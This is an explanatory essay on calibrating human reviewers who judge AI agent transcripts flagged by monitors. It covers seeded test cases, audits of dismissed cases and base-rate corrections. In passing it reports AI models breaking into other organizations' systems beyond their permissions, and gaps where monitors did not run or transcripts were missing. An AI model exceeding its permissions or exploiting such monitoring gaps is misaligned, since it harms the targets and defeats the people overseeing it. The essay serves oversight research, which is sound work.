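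A manager who looked only at this question would conclude that the training had backfired. Companies are likely to make the same mistake with reviewers, because rare misbehavior will usually come as a surprise. If a company checks ratings only after an incident, reviewers who gave that transcript a well-founded 1% chance of misbehavior will look worse than colleagues who are too suspicious of everything.

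### Training without a teacher

Experiments with automatic training have had mixed results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used football forecasts to test an app that gives general calibration training without expert instructors. They found an improvement using a matching analysis, which compares people who are alike in other recorded respects. The effect was modest, so they call the result only a proof of concept.

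*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two larger experiments, with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose the more populous of two cities and gave their confidence. Some were told only whether they were right. Others also received a score after each answer and were told after each block of questions whether they had been over- or underconfident. Neither group became better calibrated. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's learners improved with similar information, but an experimenter discussed it with them, and that discussion may be hard to replace.

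Another cheap method is to show people an AI's probabilities while they practice. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, novices practiced judging blood cells with a classifier's predictions in view, then judged new cells alone. The classifier was about 94% accurate for everyone, but some people saw underconfident probabilities, some saw probabilities that matched its accuracy, and some saw only its yes-or-no answers. The underconfident probabilities reduced people's calibration error by about a third, from 0.063 to 0.041, but gave no clear advantage in discrimination. The other displays made no clear difference to calibration.

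Reviewers who see a monitor's score beside every transcript may likewise start to imitate how it uses the scale. In the experiment, novices learned to stay closer to the middle of the scale, which suited them because their estimates had been too extreme and half of the images were cancerous. If a monitor routinely gives harmless transcripts a score of 20 or 30, reviewers could learn to be much too suspicious, even when its scores rank the cases well.

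### How much training helps and for how long

More hours of training did not reliably bring more improvement.

| Study | Length of training | When the researchers measured the effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | 2 minutes | Immediately | Brier score 6% better |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Under 30 minutes | Over 11 weeks of forecasts | Modestly better calibration and Brier score |
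| Chang and colleagues | Up to an hour | Over each tournament year, about nine months | Brier score 6–12% better |
| Kelly and Mandel | 3–4 hours | Usually one or two days later | Less overconfidence on ranges, more underconfidence on true-or-false statements |

The tournament forecasters' improvement is more impressive than the officials', although the percentages are similar. The officials started out worse than someone who always answers 50%, so almost any increase in caution would have helped them. The untrained forecasters averaged between 0.17 and 0.21 on the same scale, answering questions that IARPA had chosen to be difficult. Training improved forecasters' discrimination as well as their caution.

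The tournaments also provide the strongest evidence that the effects of training last. Moore and colleagues found that the benefit didn't fade over the forecasting year. They think feedback may have helped it last, since every forecaster regularly received Brier scores once questions began to close. Feedback alone can't explain the benefit, because untrained forecasters received the same scores and stayed more overconfident. Nobody tested whether the benefit would have lasted without feedback, which reviewers don't get if they never learn how their cases turned out.

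### From world events to transcripts

A company shouldn't expect its reviewers to match the tournament results. The forecasters were unusually well educated, chose which questions to answer, and mostly spent several hours a week on research, whereas reviewers work through whatever the monitor sends them. Friedman's officials answered quickly on subjects someone else had picked, so their results may be a better guide to how reviewers would do without training. The tournament results suggest what training could achieve with plenty of time and feedback.

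IARPA also tried to avoid questions whose answers seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Most suspicion probabilities would fall below 10%, so the tournaments provide little evidence about the range reviewers would use most. Moore and colleagues' measure of confidence limits the evidence further because it includes only the outcome each forecaster thought most likely, which for a reviewer would nearly always be "harmless".

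The biggest difference between forecasters and reviewers is how they learn the truth. IARPA's questions had clear rules for deciding the answer and stayed open for an average of 114 days. Forecasters eventually find out whether a president resigned or a ceasefire held, even when governments hide their plans. A reviewer judges what an agent knew, partly from the agent's own account. If that account is misleading and the reviewer believes it, the case is closed as harmless. A company that then scores the reviewer against its closed cases will count the mistake as a success, and regular feedback of this kind would train reviewers to repeat it.

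Of everything in the training, comparison classes would probably transfer best. A reviewer could start from how often full investigations of similar flags have found misbehavior, then adjust for what is unusual about the transcript. Reviewers could also follow the advice to be less certain more safely, because when in doubt they would move toward the rate for similar cases instead of toward 50%. But to calculate those rates, companies would first need enough reliably investigated cases, including some that reviewers had dismissed.

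## Practice cases with known answers

A company can get cases with known answers by fully investigating real transcripts or by constructing transcripts whose answers it already knows. Before doing either, it has to define exactly which event's probability reviewers are estimating.

### Defining the event

A reviewer's form should ask about something an investigation can settle, not about whether a case is "suspicious". It could ask for the probability of this event:

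> Two investigators with access to the logs and the person who assigned the task would agree within five working days that the agent did something it had no permission to do, after seeing clear information that this was not allowed.

One way to make "the agent knowingly exceeded its permissions" precise is to specify who decides whether it did, what evidence they use and how long they have. It also helps to replace the question of what the agent believed with what it had seen, because investigators can usually check what it had seen.

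Claims about what a model believed are hard to score. In July 2026, Anthropic described the first three incidents in which its models broke into other organizations' systems as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the real internet was a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, the company called the same actions misaligned. Investigators had rerun one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said.

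A reviewer who read the transcript and estimated a 10% chance that Mythos 5's actions were misaligned would have received a Brier penalty of 0.01 under the July verdict and 0.81 under the September one.

Under the definition above, investigators would probably count the Mythos 5 case as bad. The case of another model, Claude Opus 4.7, is harder to classify. The model recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and its instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. Any definition will leave some cases unclear, so investigators also need a rule for settling disagreements, such as a deciding vote from a third investigator.

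Reviewers whose definitions differ from the investigators' will look miscalibrated even if they judge perfectly. Suppose agents broke a rule in 60 of 1,000 transcripts. The investigators count only the 24 cases in which the agent had seen that the action wasn't allowed. In 6 of those 24, the agent also tried to hide what it had done. One reviewer, Dev, thinks the form covers any broken rule, so his probabilities add up to 60. Another, Elsa, thinks it covers only deception, so hers add up to 6. Dev's probabilities look 2.5 times as high as they should be, and Elsa's look a quarter as high as they should be.

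Calibration feedback could hide this problem instead of fixing it. Dev might learn to multiply his probabilities by 0.4, which would make their total correct. If a new model then made twice as many innocent mistakes while the number of bad cases stayed at 24, he would see 96 broken rules and his probabilities would add up to about 38.

### The cases nobody investigates

When the company investigates only the 200 transcripts that Ana rated 5% or more, it finds 20 bad cases and never learns about the four among the 800 it closed. This also distorts her Brier score. Her score on those 200 is 0.080, four times her true score, because it leaves out all the harmless cases that she correctly rated near zero.

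To fix this, the company can choose 200 of the 800 closed cases at random and investigate them just as thoroughly. Each closed case has a one-in-four chance of being chosen, so each audited case counts four times, once for itself and three times for similar cases that nobody opened. This is called inverse probability weighting. On average, the audit will find one of Ana's four missed cases, which will count as four.

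| Cases used | Estimated share that are bad | Ana's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 she rated 5% or more | 10% | 0.080 |
| Those plus 200 audited cases, without weights | 5.3% | 0.042 |
| Those plus 200 audited cases, with weights | 2.4% | 0.020 |
| All 1,000 (the true figures) | 2.4% | 0.020 |

Without the weights, the cases Ana rated highly would make up half of the sample, though they are only a fifth of her transcripts.

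The weighted estimate is right on average, but an estimate from a single audit can be far from the true number. About a third of the time, an audit of this size would find none of the four missed cases, and Ana would again appear to have missed nothing. About a fifth of the time, it would find two, and the estimate would be eight. Pooling audits from several reviewers reduces the relative error. If the company audited a quarter of the closed cases of ten reviewers like Ana, its estimate of their 40 missed cases would usually fall between about 20 and 60.

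The company could audit closed cases at different rates. For example, it could investigate half of those just below the threshold, giving each a weight of 2, and one in 20 of the rest, giving each a weight of 20. This would probably find more bad cases for the same effort, but each bad case found in the second group would add 20 to the estimate.

Weighting an audit sample cannot correct for cases that had no chance of selection. OpenAI monitored almost all of its internal coding traffic, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Investigators also estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. A company should therefore draw its audit sample from a list of everything its agents ran, not from the monitor's records.

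In August, Anthropic staff found the company's fourth incident, a break-in from January 2026, while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The first search had overlooked the transcripts, and a random audit played no part in finding them.

Audits can be expensive. When METR and another research group, Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries from the Hugging Face incident, the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000. Checking whether an agent was allowed to delete a folder should cost far less, but Ana's company would still have to investigate 200 closed cases to find, on average, a single bad one.

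### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Seeded cases are a cheaper source of practice. These are cases with known answers that a company places among real ones to train or test reviewers.

Airports have long used practice cases with known answers to test security officers who look for weapons in X-ray images of passengers' bags. Real threats are extremely rare, and people are worse at spotting things they rarely see. A system called threat image projection therefore adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to between 1% and 4% of bags. An officer who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added a threat. If it had, the officer checks the bag again without the added image. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains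 that officers also get a message when they miss a projected threat.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that these tests measure real skill. The study used data on 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 officers at one airport over four years, and on 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

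Officers who caught more projected threats also did better in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had about 1.5 times the odds of catching the real item, which would mean catching about 85% instead of the average 79%. But officers caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, so their scores overstated how well they detected real items.

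The study doesn't show that projecting threats improves detection, because it had no comparison group that worked without them. Officers caught more projected threats as the years passed, but they may have come to recognize the images. The evidence for practice away from the checkpoint is stronger. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that officers need repeated computer-based training to become and stay good at detecting threats.

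Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threats per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between officers. That is enough to divide officers roughly into stronger and weaker groups. For decisions that affect someone's job, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 projected threats per officer.

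Officers saw an average of 345 projected threats every six months. If a company seeded transcripts at the airport's target rate of 2.9%, a reviewer who read 50 transcripts a week would take more than a year to see 100 seeded ones, so companies will probably need separate practice sessions as well.

Reviewers who give probabilities also need harmless seeded cases. If a company seeded only bad transcripts, a reviewer who answered 100% every time would get a perfect score on them. The airport's system recorded hits and misses on projected threats but kept no usable record of individual officers' false alarms. Some airport systems avoid this problem by showing complete prerecorded bags, with and without threats.

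### Synthetic attacks on a security team

*SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) tested seeded cases on work closer to transcript review. In the study, 124 students in 63 groups acted as first-line analysts using a university department's security monitoring system. The researchers replayed recorded network traffic and added two synthetic attacks. In the first, the attacker guessed a password, which set off several high-priority alerts. In the second, the attacker exploited a mail server flaw, which set off only one.

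About half of the groups saw the system's default alerts. For the rest, the researchers removed alerts unrelated to either attack, which were about policy violations such as the use of chat software. The groups had 50 minutes to investigate and could then report up to five incidents. A report counted as identifying an attack if it gave the correct network addresses for both the attacker and the victim.

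| | Default alerts | Irrelevant alerts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that reported the password attack | 31% | 39% |
| Groups that reported the mail-server attack | 28% | 55% |
| Reports about neither attack | 54 of 73 | 60 of 89 |

Removing the irrelevant alerts tripled the odds that a group would report the mail-server attack. The difference for the password attack could easily be due to chance. Among groups that identified an attack, removing the alerts did not clearly affect how well they worked out what the attacker had done.

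A company could use the same method to test a new form or a different way of showing the monitor's explanation. It would need more than one kind of seeded case, because the password attack alone would have given Rosso and colleagues no clear evidence that their change mattered. Designers evidently can't be sure how hard a case is until people have tried it. Rosso and colleagues expected the mail-server attack to be harder to find than the password attack, but slightly more groups reported it (26, compared with 22).

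The reporting rates don't apply to working reviewers, because the students knew that at least one attack was coming, could earn extra credit for identifying an attacker, and lost nothing for false reports. The scoring also couldn't show whether a group understood the attack. A company that records only whether reviewers escalate a seeded transcript won't know whether they understood the problem in it, because some will escalate it for the wrong reason.

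### How AI companies test their monitoring

OpenAI and Anthropic already use seeded cases, but their published results mostly concern monitor models, not people. According to GovAI's 2026 assessment, both companies check whether their monitors flag synthetic attacks. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these attacks, but not how many of the flagged transcripts reach a person after the later filters. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently. GovAI points out that this result means little if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. Judging Ana only by the cases she rated highly would have a similar flaw.

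The missing figures matter because each stage can miss attacks. Suppose a monitor flags 80 of 100 synthetic attacks, later filters forward 56 of those to reviewers, and reviewers escalate 42. If the company publishes only the first figure, its monitoring will seem to catch 80% of attacks when it catches 42%.

GovAI asks companies to publish how much of their agents' output they monitor, what share of synthetic attacks reaches human review, what share of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. It adds that the two shares are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

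A company that collected suspicion probabilities could report how suspicious reviewers were of each attack, as well as the share they escalated. In the example above, reviewers dismissed 14 of the 56 attacks they saw. If they rated those 14 just below the escalation threshold, lowering the threshold slightly would catch most of them. If they rated those attacks at 0.1%, they need to learn what they overlooked.

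Little public evidence exists about this stage. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated its summaries or human review, and occasionally changes its filters without checking how many attacks the changed filters would miss. METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026, but its published account doesn't mention any test of escalation or review.

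### When seeded cases are too easy

Many of the airports' projected threats look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 images from their own airport and found 34% unrealistic in some way. Sometimes the weapon appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or was somewhere no attacker would put it, such as on top of a small purse. Officers found these faults in 65% of the images with a threat added to loose items in a tray, but in 8% of those with one added to a bag.

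A seeded transcript can have similar faults. The harmful action may not fit the work around it, or it may be something no real agent would do in that situation. Reviewers who notice this will score higher than they would on real attacks. Suppose they recognize 34 of 100 seeded attacks as artificial and catch all of them, but catch only 60% of the rest. They will catch 74% overall, but would catch only 60% of real attacks as hard as the ones they didn't recognize as artificial.

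Recognizable tests could do more damage when reviewers report probabilities, because a reviewer can give the tests 99% and nearly everything else close to zero. Their Brier score on the seeded cases would be excellent, but they would be learning to treat ambiguous evidence as harmless. Buser and colleagues also mention that officers who see only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it didn't add a threat. Reviewers who have seen only staged misbehavior could become complacent in the same way when they learn that a case is real.

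Easy cases also make it hard to tell reviewers apart. At the airport, the number of projected threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 over the four years, probably because more officers were catching nearly all of them.

Companies can also stage only the kinds of misbehavior they have thought of. Anthropic didn't anticipate its models' break-ins when it tested them before release. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within the permitted systems. Real incidents are therefore valuable as practice cases. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, but such a well-known case would be more useful for teaching than for testing.

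To find out whether reviewers can recognize its seeded cases, a company could mix them with real ones and ask reviewers which are which. The real cases must also contain misbehavior, because otherwise reviewers could do well by guessing that all the misbehavior was staged.

### A day of practice

Here is how a company might run a one-day session for new reviewers. Most of its parts come from the experiments on forecasters, students and programmers, but nobody appears to have tested this exact combination.

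The trainer chooses 40 transcripts, of which 12 are bad. Some are real cases that investigators have resolved, including a few that reviewers had closed before an audit. The rest are seeded cases that colleagues have already tried. Several harmless transcripts look bad, and several bad ones look routine. The trainer tells the reviewers that about 30% of the cases are bad, and that they must adjust for a much lower rate in their real work.

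1. The reviewers read the definition and discuss two examples. In one, an agent broke a rule by mistake, which doesn't count.
2. Each reviewer rates 20 transcripts alone. For each one, they write down a probability before seeing the monitor's score, then the best reason they might be wrong, then a final probability. The form accepts values as low as 0.1%.
3. The trainer shows each reviewer the sum of their probabilities beside the number of bad cases, along with the team's calibration curve from earlier sessions.
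4. An investigator goes through the cases where the reviewer was furthest from the answer and points out which details settled the matter.
5. The reviewers rate the other 20 transcripts and get the same feedback.

Suppose Dev's first 20 probabilities add up to 8.5, and six of the cases were bad. Chance could easily explain a gap that small, so the trainer shouldn't tell him to lower all his numbers. The trainer will learn more by going through the individual cases. If the harmless cases he rated highest were all honest mistakes, he is still counting every broken rule as misbehavior, and he needs to reread the definition. If they have nothing in common, he may be too suspicious in general, and his totals from later sessions will show whether he is.

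At 12 bad cases a day, Dev would need eight or nine sessions to see 100, about the number that gave the airport a rough measure of each officer's skill. The company could spread these sessions over several months and use new transcripts each time so that he doesn't recognize them. It could also train half of its new reviewers first, then have both halves rate the same audited real cases before the second half starts training. Comparing their ratings would show whether the training improves reviewers' judgment of real transcripts, not only practice ones.

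## How rare misbehavior distorts probabilities

New reviewers who practice on a set of cases where 30% are bad will then work on a queue where the share may be one in a thousand or less. A transcript that warranted a 60% probability of misbehavior during practice warrants a far lower one in the queue, even if it contains the same evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference. People adjust for this difference poorly, and experiments have found that they adjust too little in some cases and too much in others.

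### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor flags 99% of the bad transcripts and 1% of the harmless ones. A million transcripts will include 100 bad ones, of which the monitor flags 99. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged transcripts, just under 1%, are bad.

Bayes' rule puts this calculation into a formula. The probability that a flagged transcript is bad, written P(bad | flag), is

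P(bad) × P(flag | bad) / [P(bad) × P(flag | bad) + P(harmless) × P(flag | harmless)].

With these numbers, it is 0.0001 × 0.99 / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01), or 0.0098.

Axelsson (2000) used the same numbers for a medical test in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* and admitted to finding the result surprising. The base-rate fallacy is judging such a case without considering how rare the condition is. A reviewer would commit it by giving every flagged transcript a 99% probability of misbehavior because the monitor is described as "99% accurate".

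Reducing the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor flags, helps a great deal, but catching more bad transcripts would barely help because the monitor already catches nearly all of them.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million transcripts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

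Axelsson applied this reasoning to software that detects break-ins on a small computer network. The network produced a million log records a day, and two break-ins affected about 20 of them. Even if the software flagged all of those records, wrongly flagging just one in 100,000 harmless records would mean that only two-thirds of its alarms were right. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% would be right.

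Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that detectors had improved too little since then to keep up with the growth in data. At typical error rates, a detector checking 2.5 terabytes of traffic a day would raise about 440,000 false alarms an hour, enough to occupy 37,000 analysts. That estimate counts every packet of data separately. A company has far fewer transcripts to check, because a transcript is much larger than a packet.

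Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different quantities, including the share of alarms that are false. In the first example, 1% of harmless transcripts are flagged but 99% of flags are false, so a company should ask which quantity a vendor means. It should also ask how common attacks were in the test data. In one data set Erbacher mentions, 40% of the cases were attacks, and on such a set 98.5% of the same monitor's flags would be right.

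Filtering raises the base rate that reviewers start from. In Anthropic's pipeline, about 50 of every 100,000 monitored items remain after both automatic stages. If one item in 10,000 were bad and neither stage missed any, 10 of those 50 would be bad, a base rate of 20%. That rate already reflects the monitor's flag, so reviewers who start from it shouldn't raise their probability again because the item was flagged.

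### Rare targets and missed targets

In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in images somewhat like those airport screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 people, who looked for a tool among 3 to 18 gray objects. Each person saw 1,400 images, in blocks where tools were common, less common or rare. The researchers told people on screen which kind of block was coming and warned them not to start answering "no" automatically. These are the results for the ten people who couldn't change their answers.

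| Images with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 |

The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of discrimination that doesn't depend on how willing people are to say yes. It is the share of tools found minus the false-alarm rate, after both are converted into standard deviations on a bell curve. Finding 90% of the tools converts to 1.28 and a false-alarm rate of 0.70% converts to −2.46, so d′ is 3.74.

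People could tell images with tools from images without them equally well in all three blocks. When tools were rare, they needed stronger evidence before saying yes, so they missed more tools and raised fewer false alarms. The d′ values are rough because the ten people raised fewer than 20 false alarms between them.

The other ten people could press a key to reverse their previous answer. They missed 4%, 10% and 10% of the tools, so rarity had little effect on them. Many evidently noticed the tool just after pressing "no". Reviewers who spend several minutes on a transcript are less likely to answer too fast, as Fleck and Mitroff point out about radiologists, but a button for reopening the last case would cost a company very little.

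The wider evidence also shows that people mainly become less willing to say yes when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised people's threshold for saying yes by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but did not reliably change their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results. Few of the studies tested targets rarer than 1%.

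### What a probability report can and can't fix

It is often sensible to say yes less when targets are rare, because by Bayes' rule the same evidence then supports a lower probability. But when a reviewer who answers only yes or no raises their threshold, the bad cases they stop flagging can't be told apart from the harmless ones. If the reviewer instead lowers a reported probability from 40% to 2%, the company can still decide to investigate at 2%. This is one of the better arguments for collecting probabilities of misbehavior, although these experiments recorded only yes-or-no answers and so can't show whether people would lower their probabilities by the right amount.

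Asking for probabilities doesn't help if the reviewer never took in the evidence. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading theory that when targets are rare, people require more evidence before they call something a target and give up searching sooner. A reviewer who skips the last third of a transcript will honestly report a low probability, and no later adjustment can recover the evidence they skipped. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most missed rare targets to wandering attention. If that explanation is right, companies would learn little from the low ratings of a reviewer whose attention wandered.

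A particular kind of misbehavior can be much rarer than misbehavior in general. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches to study how well people find very rare items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a search game looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They found those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. A reviewer who sees an overeager file deletion every week may therefore be good at spotting deletions and still miss the first case of an agent tampering with its own logs. Overall accuracy would hide that weakness, so a company should check accuracy separately for each kind of misbehavior.

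### When people widen their idea of a threat

People can also become more likely to say yes when the thing they are looking for becomes rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at 50% didn't change their judgments.

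The effect appeared even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer or asked them to answer consistently. Offering $10 to the five most consistent students seems to have weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

Two further experiments used judgments more like a reviewer's. In one, 48 students decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rare, the students began to judge milder faces as threatening. In the other, 84 students acted as an ethics board and read 240 short research proposals. After the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a plan to give people an itch-causing plant as a remedy for itching.

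The ethics experiment is the closest of these to transcript review, because the students read descriptions of behavior and decided whether it was acceptable. However, none of the experiments had objectively correct answers, so although the researchers could show that people's standards had moved, they couldn't show that the later standards were worse or that people's ability to tell cases apart had changed.

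Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found one reason for the conflicting results. They repeated the dot experiment online and analyzed data from 51 people who each did the task with and without feedback. Once blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue when told after every dot whether they were right, and more dots blue without that feedback. Discrimination stayed largely the same either way.

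Lyu and colleagues suggest that without feedback, people notice only that they keep saying no, and may suspect that they have become too strict. They suggest that people who get feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say yes less.

The widening is the less dependable of the two effects. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, it didn't appear among people who had done the feedback version first. Caruso and colleagues also describe *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, in which people looked for cancerous blood cells. Feedback made both novices and experts stricter when those cells were rare, but without feedback neither group's standards clearly changed.

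### Which error to expect from reviewers

Reviewers will probably become too strict about what they escalate if they quickly learn the result of nearly every escalation. Most results will be "harmless", and each one will discourage them from escalating again. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer increased this shift by about one standard deviation. Summaries after a block of answers had no clear effect, though that evidence comes from a single publication. Showing reviewers monthly totals therefore seems safer than sending each result as it arrives.

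Reviewers are more likely to widen their idea of what is suspicious when they get no feedback, the question is vague, and misbehavior has recently become rarer. Suppose a company fixes its agents' habit of uploading files to public websites. Reviewers who used to see several uploads a week now see almost none, and may start to rate untidy file names or unrequested comments as suspicious. The number of cases rated suspicious would then stay level even though the fix had worked.

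A precise definition of misbehavior should make this less likely but probably won't eliminate it, since a plain instruction to be consistent didn't stop the students. Reviewers could also compare doubtful cases with a few resolved ones they keep at hand.

Reviewers who have just finished training may be especially prone to suspicion. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, Tai, Grange and Honey (2026) had 48 students play firefighters who removed explosive cylinders from virtual buildings. Each building held 25 cylinders. In training, about six of these were explosive for half of the students and about two for the other half.

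Before the test, the researchers correctly told some of the students who had trained with six that there were now "far fewer". These students still removed more harmless cylinders than students who had trained with two all along. The groups had only 12 members each, and removing a harmless cylinder had little downside beyond the time it took, so the extra caution may have been partly deliberate. Even so, telling the students about the change evidently didn't cancel the effect of practicing with many bad cases. Tai and colleagues suggest regularly changing the number of hazards during training. A company could make 30% of the cases bad in one practice session and 5% in the next.

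### Correcting for a new base rate

Software can make the adjustment exactly if both base rates are known. The derivation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that a case is bad divided by the probability that it is harmless. A probability of 20% equals odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25.

Write Bayes' rule once for "bad" and once for "harmless", then divide one by the other. The long denominators cancel, leaving

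odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | bad) / P(evidence | harmless).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more often this evidence turns up in bad cases than in harmless ones, and it doesn't depend on how common bad cases are.

Suppose a reviewer trained on cases of which 20% were bad rates a transcript 60%. The odds that the case was bad were 0.25 before the evidence and 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, after it, so the likelihood ratio is 6. In a stream where 0.1% of cases are bad, the starting odds are 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.001. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of about 0.006, so the right report is about 0.6%.

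In general, if the reviewer reports *p* after training at a base rate of *b*, and the new base rate is *n*, the corrected report *r* satisfies

*r* / (1 − *r*) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *b*) / *b*] × [*n* / (1 − *n*)].

| Rating where 20% are bad | Likelihood ratio | Where 5% are bad | Where 1% are bad | Where 0.1% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 24% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
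| 90% | 36 | 65% | 27% | 3.5% |
| 99% | 396 | 95% | 80% | 28% |

The correction magnifies small differences between ratings near 100%. In the rarest stream, a rating of 99% becomes 28%, but 99.9% becomes 80%. Few people can tell 99% confidence from 99.9%. A rating of 100% stays at 100% however rare misbehavior is, which is another reason to keep 0% and 100% off the form.

The formula assumes that the reviewer was well calibrated in training, that bad cases look the same in training and at work, and that harmless cases do too. Practice sets can easily violate the last assumption, because trainers pick harmless cases that look bad. Suppose a certain kind of command appears in 60% of bad cases and in 10% of the harmless practice cases, but in only 1% of harmless cases at work. Its likelihood ratio is 6 in practice and 60 at work. At a base rate of 0.1%, the reviewer should report 5.7%, but the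 formula gives 0.6%, which is far too low. A company should check corrected ratings against a random sample of investigated cases before relying on them.

### Whether telling reviewers the rate is enough

Simply telling people the base rate has had weak effects on yes-or-no decisions. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* describes an experiment by Lau and Huang (2010), who told people that targets would appear in either 50% or 10% of images and independently set the true share to 50% or 10%. People's errors followed the true share. However, they may not have believed the researchers, and the banknote paper cites other work in which expectations did matter.

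Fleck and Mitroff's participants had accurate notices but still didn't adjust fully, if their averages are a fair guide. The odds of a tool fell 49-fold from the blocks with 50% tools to those with 2%. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, participants raised their threshold as if the odds had fallen only about 19-fold.

Reviewers may do better when they report probabilities, because they can start from the base rate, as trained forecasters did with comparison classes. But going from 60% to 0.6% is a much larger adjustment than most of those forecasters had to make.

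It would be safer to let reviewers rate cases as if 20% were bad, a rate they know from practice, and leave the conversion entirely to software. If a reviewer who knows that misbehavior is rare lowers the 60% to 10% on their own, the formula turns this 10% into 0.04%, which is about 13 times too low. The form should state the assumed rate beside the box, and the company should check whether reviewers are using it.

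A company could also change what reviewers experience. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses, including pairing searchers and forcing slower answers. Of these, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback, inserted into long stretches without feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. A company could create such bursts with seeded cases. But if the bursts work mainly by making reviewers say yes more readily, a company that collects probabilities could get the same result by lowering its escalation threshold, without distorting anyone's ratings.

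### When nobody knows the true rate

At very low base rates, the corrected report is almost proportional to the base rate. If the company knows only that between 0.01% and 1% of cases are bad, a practice rating of 60% could correspond to a corrected probability anywhere from 0.06% to 5.7%. The reviewer can't narrow that range by being more careful. The company should record the likelihood ratio as well as the final probability, so that it can recalculate old ratings when it learns more about the base rate.

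Within one stream, the correction never changes the order of the cases, so a company that can investigate only ten should take the ten with the highest ratings, and it can do this without knowing the rate of misbehavior. Comparing cases from different streams does require the rates. A case rated 60% at the practice rate should be corrected to 5.7% in a stream where 1% of cases are bad, which puts it ahead of a case rated 90% in a stream where 0.1% are bad.

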